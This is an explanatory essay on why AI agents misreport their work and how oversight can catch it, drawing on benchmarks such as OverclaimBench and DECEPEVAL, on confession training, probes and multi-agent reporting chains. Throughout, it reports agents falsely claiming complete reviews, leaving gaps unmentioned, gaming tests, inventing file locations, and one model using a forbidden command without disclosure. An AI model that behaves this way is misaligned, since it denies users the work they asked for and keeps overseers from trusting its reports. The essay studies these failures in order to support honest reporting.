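Suppose training produces the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, but another behaviour is actually better. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained one has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J*, so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. The evaluator therefore either overestimates the work more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less. In the second case, which they call overjustification, the agent has sacrificed useful work to make a good impression, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. An evaluator who is too suspicious of gaps in the log can cause overjustification, because the agent then fills the log with unnecessary detail.

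In simulations of the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. But the simulations used tiny artificial problems and a simulated evaluator, not language models. The theoretical model also leaves out the agent's own account of its work, since the evaluator sees only what the computer's state reveals. Applying it to final reports therefore extends it, but the extension is natural because a sentence claiming success is even easier to produce than a clean log. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by other groups in which language models behaved deceptively when their evaluators had limited information or time.

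Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks poor grading explains much of the behavior he sees in AI agents. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects. Opus 4.5 regularly declared large tasks finished when parts were undone, often with a long list of what it had completed. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a program couldn't easily check the result. Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping steps where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

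When Greenblatt asked whether the model had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It evidently had access to the information, which counts against a simple mistake. But a question can also prompt a model to check something it would otherwise have ignored. Greenblatt doubts that the models were carrying out a plan to deceive him, and attributes the behaviour mostly to a jumble of learned tendencies.

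His evidence is limited because he relied mainly on his own experience with unusually hard tasks and couldn't see how Anthropic graded its models. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year. The OverclaimBench results suggest that newer models still had a similar problem some months later, though on different tasks.

### False reports without a motive

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, study the same behaviour as Guo and colleagues but call it "completion unfaithfulness" because they consider the word "deception" ambiguous. They treat it as a mismatch between the report and the record rather than as evidence of intent. By their definition, an agent that can't open a file and guesses the answer is faithful if it discloses the guess.

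A model could learn to write false reports even if no grader rewarded them. Suppose it learns from 1,000 coding sessions, and 950 of them end with a developer finishing the job and writing a summary that says so. The easiest pattern to learn is that sessions end with such a summary. Because these summaries were almost always true, training would do little to teach the model to check them against the work. If it were then asked to review 240 proofs, it might stop early and still report that it had reviewed them all.

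Even a perfect grader might not stop agents from falsely reporting success. If it gives every failed attempt a score of zero regardless of the report, admitting failure scores no better than falsely claiming success. Meanwhile, every real success that ends with a claim of success strengthens the tendency to make such claims.

Some of the evidence fits both explanations. OverclaimBench agents that had read very little still claimed complete reviews, which either habit or a reward for looking finished could explain. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and others that favours the reward explanation. It suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders want, including in cases where they put completion ahead of honesty.

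A developer could test the two explanations by training two copies of a model, one with graders who see only the final report and one with graders who check the whole transcript. If rewards for appearances cause the false reports, the first copy should make many more of them than the second. If both copies made them equally often, habit or error would be the better explanation.

### Whether a theory of employees fits a model

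The reward explanation treats a model in training like a manager with a contract, a comparison many researchers now make. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists would call alignment a principal–agent problem, since it means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal–agent theory applies to systems in which agents have private information and goals that conflict with the principal's. AI agents clearly have private information, such as the contents of the files they read. Some of the evidence for conflicting goals comes from simulations in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. But agents in OverclaimBench misreported their work without any such threat, so a false report doesn't by itself show that an agent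 has goals of its own.

The theory may also mislead when used to predict how much harm AI agents will do. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias) that one scenario of AI catastrophe didn't fit the large literature on agency failures. He thought it implied enormous agency rents, which are the gains agents make because principals can't monitor them perfectly. In Levitt and Snyder's model, for example, a manager who collects 4.25 on average for effort that cost him 0.5 receives a rent of 3.75.

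Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that the literature offers little evidence either way. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Few include an agent more capable than the principal, and Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results, so a finding about sales commissions may not apply to anything else.

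The assumption that the principal knows every action the agent could take does not hold for some false reports. A director knows that her manager might withhold a test log, but a user who asks for a download may never imagine that the agent will fabricate the file, as some agents did in Guo and colleagues' tests.

In other respects, training fits the theory better than employment does. Levitt and Snyder assume that a principal can't pay less than a minimum wage, but a developer can give a model a negative score. A director may also break her promise about how she will react to bad news, while training software applies its scoring rule automatically. Still, designers set the scores and can't be sure what motives will result. A reader's comment on Carlier and Davidson's post, that the "contract" with an AI is really a metaphor for designers setting its motives directly, is therefore too optimistic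 if taken literally.

The conditions for honest reporting concern whether a false claim or an admission scores higher on average, because training tends to strengthen whichever does. They don't depend on those motives, so they apply to a model in training even if it has no motives at all. They don't apply directly to a model in use, because its reports aren't scored.

### Offering the agent a reason to lie

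Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested whether agents in use respond to incentives mentioned in the prompt. They built 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional settings, such as clinical medicine and aviation safety. Both versions of a task have the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contains routine instructions, while the induced version adds one of four things:

- Pressure is a threatened loss, such as an editor's warning that the agent may be replaced if it misses a deadline.
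- An incentive is a possible gain, such as a better ranking.
- Opportunity means that nobody will check some part of the work.
- Conflict means that two requirements can't both be met honestly.

The tasks fall into three groups. In 550 pairs the agent uses tools and reports the results, and in another 550 it carries out a long task during which the facts change. The remaining 432 are coding tasks in which it might exploit the tests instead of solving the problem. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged whether each run was deceptive. Its verdicts matched those of human volunteers in 97% of a sample of 100.

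The table shows the percentage of runs judged deceptive, first in the neutral version and then in the induced one.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 5 → 46 | 11 → 27 | 6 → 85 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 → 67 | 13 → 28 | 55 → 97 |
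| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 → 36 | 22 → 68 | 53 → 79 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19 → 78 | 7 → 44 | 51 → 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 → 81 | 4 → 22 | 22 → 99 |
| Average | 10 → 51 | 10 → 37 | 31 → 87 |

Models deceived more often in the induced version of the tasks than in the neutral version in all 27 combinations of model and task group, by an average of 41.64 percentage points. A model that rarely deceived in the neutral version could still deceive often in the induced one. Grok 4.5, for example, deceived in about 3% of neutral long tasks and nearly all induced ones.

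These results are hard to explain by error alone. In the neutral tool-use tasks, the agents misreported about one failure in ten, so they could usually recognise and correctly describe a failure. With the same facts and an extra sentence or two, they misreported about half. Error is a more plausible explanation for the long tasks, where an agent has to notice that new information contradicts an earlier record. An agent that overlooks the contradiction leaves the same false record as one that hides it.

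It is less clear that the agents were pursuing the rewards on offer. In one task, an agent tries to download an aircraft inspection document but gets an error. The neutral instruction is to "provide the evidence status" for a routine review. The induced version is "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." This tells the agent that nobody can check its answer, but it also calls for a location that doesn't exist. An agent might invent one because it expects to get away with it, or because it follows instructions too literally. A model might also lie when offered a reward because people in its training data often do. Xu, Yu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, but the judge scored only whether the agent had misrepresented the situation it had been shown, so the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

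In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the least in the seven models not made by DeepSeek. If this holds generally, a user who promises an agent a reward for success may get more false reports than one who threatens it. But each task design used only one kind of inducement, so the incentive and pressure tasks also differed in other ways. The incentives may also have been stronger than the threats.

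Claude Opus 5 deceived less often when given more inducements to do so, contrary to what a simple theory of incentives would predict. Xu, Yu and colleagues gave it tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Deception fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of the transcripts contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model recognised the combined prompt as an attempt to manipulate it. If no run counted as both a refusal and a deception, deception also fell from about 77% to 45% of the runs in which the model didn't refuse.

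That experiment covered one model and one order of inducements, but it suggests that an ordinary-looking incentive is more dangerous than a crude bribe, because it doesn't trigger the model's safety training. A user who writes "we need this approved by five o'clock to win the contract" isn't trying to corrupt the agent and won't expect a refusal.

### Reminding the agent before it reports

If an agent has the relevant information and fails to use it, a well-timed reminder might be enough. Xu, Song and colleagues built a system to determine when to give one. They ran three small open models on tasks like those of Guo and colleagues, and on similar tasks that the agents could complete. This produced 3,210 usable runs, 940 of them with unfaithful reports. At each step, they recorded the numbers the model computed internally while processing text. They fitted a simple statistical classifier,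 called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the final report would be unfaithful.

When the predicted risk passes a threshold, the system interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether its evidence supports its progress, whether any file or tool failed, and whether it used a substitute it should disclose. The agent repeats the check before delivering the final report. This reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average. If an agent concealed 80 of 100 failures, a reduction of that size would leave about 48 concealed and raise the disclosure rate from 0.20 to 0.52.

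The probe detected unfaithful reports somewhat better than the strongest language-model judge that Xu, Song and colleagues compared it with. That doesn't prove that the models knew their reports would be false, because the probe may partly have learned to detect a broken tool. Every unfaithful run came from a task that the agent couldn't complete, while many of the faithful runs came from tasks that it could.

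Reminders prevented some unfaithful reports, which suggests that agents misreport more from habit than from intent to deceive, since an agent trying to deceive the user could also answer the check falsely. But more than half of the unfaithful reports remained. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of proprietary models don't have.

### Confessions

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train honesty directly. After a model answers, they ask it for a second report, called a confession. The model has to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, including unstated ones, assess whether it followed each one, and mention anything it is unsure about. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the score for the original answer.

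Members of the team compare this to giving the model an "anonymous tip line", in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Unlike a real informer, a model that cheated can collect a reward for turning itself in and keep what it earned by cheating. In the penalty condition, the loss *L* from admitting a setback is therefore zero, so the developer needs no extra penalty for concealment.

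The arrangement shouldn't encourage cheating either, because the grader rewards confessions for accuracy, not for admitting guilt. A model that followed every instruction and says so gets the same reward as one that admits breaking them. Even if the grader misses a false confession, lying gets no more reward than honesty, provided that honest confessions receive full marks. But because the model keeps its reward for the original answer, confessions don't make it work harder or stop it from claiming success in the main report. They therefore help a user only if somebody shows them to her.

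OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5-Thinking in situations that differed from those in training, measuring how often the model confessed to a particular kind of misbehaviour when it had misbehaved. The model already confessed fairly often without special training, and training improved the rate modestly.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who has worked on similar methods, doubts that this improvement came from greater honesty. Nothing in OpenAI's training or tests clearly gave the model a reason to lie in its confessions, so there may have been no dishonesty to correct. OpenAI's researchers examined the trained model's incorrect confessions and found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. They later found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's incorrect confessions either. Marks concluded that the trained model probably gives more thorough confessions, which is useful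 but isn't the same as being more willing to tell the truth.

The OpenAI team accepted that this might be right but didn't rule out an improvement in honesty. They pointed to an experiment in which a model had to write lines with a set number of words and learned to fool a weak grader about the count. As it got better at this, the grader caught fewer of its wrong answers, but the model admitted nearly all of them in its confessions. This is close to what a director fears, an agent that gets good at making failed work look successful. However, the researchers didn't run the experiment without confession training. Marks suspects the model would have confessed just as readily, because he has seen no evidence that models that learn to cheat become more likely to deny it when asked.

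His own group's results suggest that such training helps when it covers situations where the model would otherwise lie. After the group trained models to report honestly in those situations, the models' average honesty across five tests rose from 27% to 52%. Three of the tests used models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie about something else. Training on questions that a model already answers honestly doesn't seem to have this effect. The group also tried to create a special section of the output in which the model would always tell the truth, but the model repeated the same lies there. Training it to be more honest in general worked at least as well.

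Developers therefore need to find the cases in which an agent misreports its work and train on those. A confession about 240 proofs, for example, is useful for training only if the agent sometimes claims to have read proofs it never opened and the grader can tell when it does.

### Paying for an admitted failure

A developer can also reward the agent for admitting failure in its main report. The audit condition determines how large that reward must be. Suppose success scores 1, a false claim that the grader catches scores 0, and false claims pass 60% of the time. A false claim then scores 0.6 on average, so an honest admission must score at least 0.6.

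In Levitt and Snyder's model, paying for warnings weakened the manager's incentive to work. Here lying has already weakened the agent's incentive, because an agent that lies about every failure gets 0.6 when it fails, only 0.4 less than when it succeeds. Giving the same 0.6 for honestly reported failures leaves that difference unchanged. Suppose each serious attempt lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 because the developer penalises long answers. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%, whether the agent would otherwise get 0.6 by lying or by admitting defeat.

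The argument holds exactly only for an agent that lies about every failure. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted a fifth of their failures on average. An agent that does this, and gets no reward for admitting a failure, earns an average of 0.48 when it fails, so it gains 0.52 by succeeding instead. A reward of 0.6 for honestly reporting failure would reduce that gain to 0.40.

The table shows how the necessary reward depends on the grader.

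| Share of false claims that pass | Reward needed for honest failure | Extra reward for success | Chance of success above which a costly attempt is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | never |

A small reward for admitting failure is therefore enough to keep an agent honest when checks catch most false claims. But when nearly every false claim passes, the developer would have to reward an admitted failure almost as much as a success, which would leave the agent little reason to try. Greenblatt saw the most misreporting on these hard-to-check tasks. A reward of 0.6 for every admitted failure would be too low for them, and higher than necessary for tasks where false claims seldom pass.

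Negative scores for false claims reduce the reward needed for honesty. If 60% of false claims pass the grader, scoring the caught ones at -1 instead of 0 lowers that reward from 0.6 to 0.2. But the grader will also reject some true claims, and a harsh penalty for those would teach the agent to express doubt about work it had finished.

Developers can also reduce the share of false reports that pass the grader by including tasks they know to be impossible. Any claim of success on such a task is false, so it can't fool the grader. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way in 2025, rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible.

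If the agent can't tell impossible tasks from ordinary ones, the impossible tasks work like random audits. Suppose they account for half of the agent's failures, and 60% of false claims of success pass on ordinary tasks. Since none pass on impossible tasks, a false claim has a 30% chance of passing overall, so an honest admission needs to score only 0.3. The developer could instead reward admissions only on impossible tasks, where she can be sure they are true. A full score of 1 is then enough if those tasks make up at least 37.5% of the failures. But an agent that can recognise an impossible task, for instance from an unusual error message, may learn to admit failure only there.

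The results for OpenAI's models are consistent with this patchy learning. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was always honest about missing files but not about a missing tool. The newer GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra had the lowest rates of deception in Xu, Yu and colleagues' neutral tool-use tasks, where a failed tool returns an explicit error. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models admitted the smallest shares of the gaps in their work in OverclaimBench, where every tool worked. Claude Opus 5 admitted the largest share there but had the highest rate of deception in the neutral long tasks.

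Training on impossible tasks teaches an agent to admit that something prevented it from succeeding. Skipping files in a long review is closer to poor effort than to meeting an obstacle, and GPT-5.6 may never have learned to report it. This is a guess, because the benchmarks don't show how OpenAI trained the model or whether it kept the method it used for GPT-5.

The form of the misreporting also differed between developers. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models left the gap unmentioned in 99 of their 205 misleading reports and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 106. The three Claude models left it unmentioned in 15 of 138. A grader that penalized false statements but ignored omissions would encourage a model to leave gaps unmentioned, so the score also has to depend on what the agent discloses.

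A developer could teach agents to admit poor effort by giving them long, tedious review tasks that they are able to finish, then using the tool records to count the files they open. This count catches nearly every false claim of a complete review, so a small reward for admitting that some files went unread should be enough to encourage honest reports. The agent would still get a much larger reward for reading all the files.

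## How subagents' bad news reaches, or fails to reach, a human overseer

An agent that admits it left files unread helps the user only if the admission reaches her. She can find it in the final report when one agent does all the work, but when an orchestrator divides the work among subagents, at least one other agent, which didn't do the reading, has to include the admission in its own report.

### One gap on its way up

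Suppose a software manager wants to know whether a payments program is ready for release, as in one of the OverclaimBench tasks. An orchestrator divides the program's 221 files among five subagents. One of them gets the 44 files that handle refunds, opens 31 and stops. One of the 13 unopened files contains a routine that processes many accounts at once but checks permission only for the first. Smyth and colleagues planted this defect in their version of the task. Another agent will combine the orchestrator's review with some test results in a status note for the manager.

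The subagent may report only that it found no serious problems in the refunds code, which is true of the 31 files it read. Even if it mentions the 13 it didn't read, the orchestrator has to fit five reports on one page and may write that the refunds code was "largely reviewed, with no blocking issues". The third agent sees only that phrase and writes "Code review: passed" in its note to the manager. None of the three had to make anything up. Gaps in a review are easier to lose than defects, because a summary usually lists findings and an unread file produces none.

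Bad news can also get lost when a system shortens a long conversation. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) notes that ChatGPT may shorten a long conversation to its newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An orchestrator with a similar limit could lose a subagent's early warning before it starts writing its report.

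If each of the three reporters independently passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, then out of 100 gaps, 80 are still reported after the first step, 64 after the second and about 51 after the third. If each of the five subagents has a 10% chance of leaving a gap, there is a 41% chance of at least one gap. If the subagents reported directly to the manager, a set of reports with no admitted gap would be accurate 90% of the time. After three layers of reporting, a note with no admitted gap is accurate only 77% of the time.

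### When reporters share a blind spot

The 51% figure assumes that each agent loses different news. Agents built on the same model, or trained by the same company, may well lose the same news. In OverclaimBench, for example, the GPT-5.6 models tended to mislead users in different ways from the Claude models. Smyth and colleagues suggest that models are under pressure to appear finished throughout post-training, the stage in which developers turn a general language model into an assistant. If so, a subagent and its orchestrator would both have learned under that pressure. The idea that related agents lose the same news is an inference from how models are trained, and the benchmark didn't measure whether two agents omit the same things.

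More bad news would get through a chain of agents that share habits about what to report than through one whose agents each drop items at random. Suppose that of 100 gaps, 50 come from broken tools, which every agent reports, and 50 from skipped work, which each agent passes on 60% of the time. Each agent would pass on 80% of a fresh batch. If agents dropped the other 20% at random, about 51 gaps would reach the manager after three layers. With shared habits, she would hear about 61, made up of all 50 broken tools and about 11 cases of skipped work. But she might conclude from the broken-tool reports that her agents were candid, although nearly four-fifths of the skipped work never reached her.

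The same habits make a second agent's check less useful. If one agent misses 20 gaps in 100, a second agent with the same miss rate but independent blind spots should find 16 of those 20. In the example with broken tools and skipped work, it finds 12. If both agents overlook the same things, it finds none. A program that counts opened files doesn't share these habits, so it is a better check on skipped work than another copy of the model.

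It also matters where the check takes place. The table returns to three independent reporters who each pass on 80%.

| Check | Share of gaps that reach the manager |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Subagents' reports against their transcripts, finding half of the omissions | 58% |
| Subagents' reports against their transcripts, finding every omission | 64% |
| Final note against the subagents' transcripts, finding half of the omissions | 76% |
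| Final note against the subagents' transcripts, finding every omission | 100% |

Checking the first report corrects only that report, and the next two agents can still lose the bad news. Comparing the final note with the original transcripts recovers what all three layers lost, but only at the end, when the manager may have less time to act. If a program counts the files each subagent opens and sends her the count directly, she gets the news early and no summary can remove it.

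### Requiring or forbidding subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in a controlled experiment with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. Each model attempted each of the five OverclaimBench tasks 20 times with subagents and 20 times without, for 1,200 runs in total. The only difference between the prompts was an instruction for the agent either to give subagents substantial parts of the review and combine their findings itself, or to do everything alone.

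| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that touched every file | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| – admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| – didn't mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| – claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |

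Delegation clearly improved the work, but for each of the six models, 83–100% of the delegated reviews that stayed incomplete didn't disclose the gap. The 83% figure is for Claude Opus 5, which left only six reviews incomplete. Overall, the disclosure rate fell from 19% when the models worked alone to 6% when they delegated. Claude Fable 5 disclosed 20 of its 57 gaps when it worked alone and none of its 22 when it delegated. The GPT-5.6 models rarely disclosed a gap in either condition, so their rates had little room to fall.

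A user who cares only whether a particular report is true should still prefer the delegated reviews. When a report mentioned no gap, the review had touched every file 69% of the time with subagents and 48% of the time without them. Agents that delegated were less candid about their failures, but they also failed less often, which had a larger effect on whether a report was true. If her tasks are so hard that delegation doesn't reduce failures, it would only make the reports less candid.

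Disclosure fell when agents used subagents, but the gaps left to disclose were also smaller. The averages imply that an incomplete review missed about 23% of the files without subagents and about 8% with them. An agent may have overlooked a small gap or thought it too minor to mention, so the fall in disclosure doesn't prove that delegation made an agent less honest about a gap of the same size.

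Another explanation is that the orchestrator was never told about the gap. An agent working alone has its own tool records, but an orchestrator may receive only a subagent's account of what it read. The Claude results give this some support. In every incomplete review without subagents, Claude either admitted the gap or falsely claimed the review was complete. With subagents, it did neither in 18 of 85 incomplete reviews, which fits with some orchestrators not knowing how much their subagents had read. But Smyth and colleagues counted the orchestrator and its subagents as one agent when they measured reading, so their results can't show whether the subagents failed to report the gap or the orchestrator failed to pass it on.

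### Passing on claims without checking them

Some evidence from a developer suggests that orchestrators repeat what subagents tell them. Before publishing its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the section honest but criticized it for not discussing how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

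Anthropic printed the review, called it broadly reasonable and said that it planned to analyse settings with several agents in future. The card shows that Opus 5 can behave this way but doesn't give a rate. Mythos 5 also found that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them. The draft had left out one piece of bad news and softened another, and Anthropic learned of both because Mythos 5 could compare the draft with the underlying records.

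Later results are more encouraging, though less specific. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than previous models and was less likely to hallucinate inputs, meaning to invent material nobody had given it. An orchestrator that hallucinates inputs might describe a subagent's report that never arrived. But a model could improve in both respects and still repeat a false claim from a report it did receive.

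Rereading all 221 files would take the orchestrator as much work as doing the review itself, but it can make quicker checks, such as whether each subagent opened the files it was given. It can also report where a claim comes from. "The refunds subagent reports that it read all 44 files; I have not checked this" is accurate even if the subagent is wrong, and the manager then knows which claim to check.

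### What developers' rules ask for

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly, then attempt the remaining instructions or, if it can't proceed, refuse. A subagent that can't open a file should therefore report this. But OpenAI also notes that a model running inside another company's application can't tell whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. A subagent is in a similar position. It may report the failure to the orchestrator, as the rule requires, without the news ever reaching a person.

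The same version gives no authority to messages from tools, and a subagent's report often arrives as one. A model should ignore instructions in these messages unless somebody with authority has told it to follow them. This stops an orchestrator from blindly obeying an instruction from a subagent, such as "Delete the old test files", but it doesn't settle whether the orchestrator should believe a claim such as "I read all 44 files".

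OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the Spec has also asked agents since September 2025 to minimise irreversible actions and disclose them, and that it gained a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. The latest revision, dated 29 October 2026, groups the guidance under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and revises the guidance on communicating side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces companies' announcements. A rule about side effects clearly covers a database that an agent deleted, but much less clearly covers a file that nobody opened, so disclosure of the unopened file depends more on the general value of honesty.

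Anthropic trains its models towards the values in Claude's constitution, and its automated audit scores how well they adhere to it. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 scored particularly high and was substantially better than earlier models at disclosing bad or lazy behaviour. But Opus 5 could also pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Mythos 5 recommended that the card acknowledge the audit's limited coverage of systems with several agents. A model can therefore score well on honesty about its own work even if no one has thoroughly tested how it reports the work of other agents.

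Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for honesty as a general value, and OpenAI adds specific rules about instructions a model can't follow and actions it can't reverse. Neither approach guarantees honest reporting. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models didn't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and GPT-5.6 models left 110 delegated reviews incomplete without disclosing the gap in 108 of them. Anthropic found through monitoring that a near-final version of Opus 5 had fetched a web page with a command its instructions forbade and hadn't told the user.

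### What an overseer can require

The manager can ask for a list of work not done, separate from the findings. OverclaimBench asked agents to explain the scope of their reviews, and most agents whose reviews had gaps didn't admit them, so a general request isn't enough. She should ask each subagent for three numbers: files assigned, files opened and files left unopened. The orchestrator then has to copy the numbers into its report without summarising them. If the five subagents were assigned 221 files and the final report accounts for 208, a simple program can flag the missing 13. A subagent could still enter a false number, but comparing it with the subagent's tool records would expose it. The list also has to include files assigned to no subagent, or the orchestrator's mistakes in dividing the work would stay hidden.

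The agents also need an acceptable way to report failure. If a subagent must mark each file "safe" or "unsafe", it has no correct answer for one it couldn't open, so the form needs a third option, "not reviewed". The orchestrator must also accept that answer. Suppose a file is unreadable and each subagent honestly reports this 80% of the time. If the orchestrator treats the honest answer as an error and tries again with a new subagent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the first five will falsely claim success. The orchestrator will then stop and pass on the false claim. A limit on retries, with every failed attempt listed in the final report, would prevent the system from retrying until a subagent claims success.

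Every claim should also lead to its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and records its messages, tool calls and results. A second model groups these records into steps and phases, then draws labelled links between them. One link might show that a command produced a table, another that a test checked a change, and a third that the table supports a claim in the final report. A reviewer can then trace the claim back to the original record.

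Kim and colleagues demonstrated the method on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality readings. Its first script failed because a software component was missing, and the graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful second run and the resulting plot. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. After the function passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points in the network, then added a safeguard and another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much of the function the agent had tested.

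These demonstrations include no user study or error rates, so they don't show that the graph helps reviewers find more false claims. The second model can also group records wrongly or draw a link that isn't there. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid to auditing and keep the original records visible.

Links to evidence are better at exposing unsupported claims than omissions. If the orchestrator claims that it reviewed all the refunds code, the manager can follow the links and find only 31 files. But if it doesn't mention the refunds code, she has no link to follow. She would notice the omission only if she had a list of what the review was supposed to cover, so she also needs the list of unfinished work. Both the links and the list depend on genuine logs. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that some agents'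 transcripts had been falsified.

Finally, she can audit a sample of the claims of success. A program can count opened files for every subagent, so she should save her time for claims that a count can't settle, such as whether an agent understood what it read. If one of the five subagents has made a false claim of this kind, checking two at random gives her a 40% chance of finding it. The audit condition gives how often a principal must check to deter an agent that would lose by being caught. A deployed agent usually loses nothing by being caught, so her checks will catch false reports without discouraging them, unless the developer uses the results in training.

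An audit can also show where bad news gets lost. Suppose an overseer examines past projects and finds 40 gaps in the subagents' transcripts. The subagents reported 32 of them (80%) to the orchestrator, which passed on 12 of those 32 (under 40%). If the subagents had reported every gap and the orchestrator had passed on the same share, the number reaching her would have risen only from 12 to 15. It would have risen to 32 if the orchestrator had passed on everything they reported, so she should start by changing how the orchestrator writes its summary.
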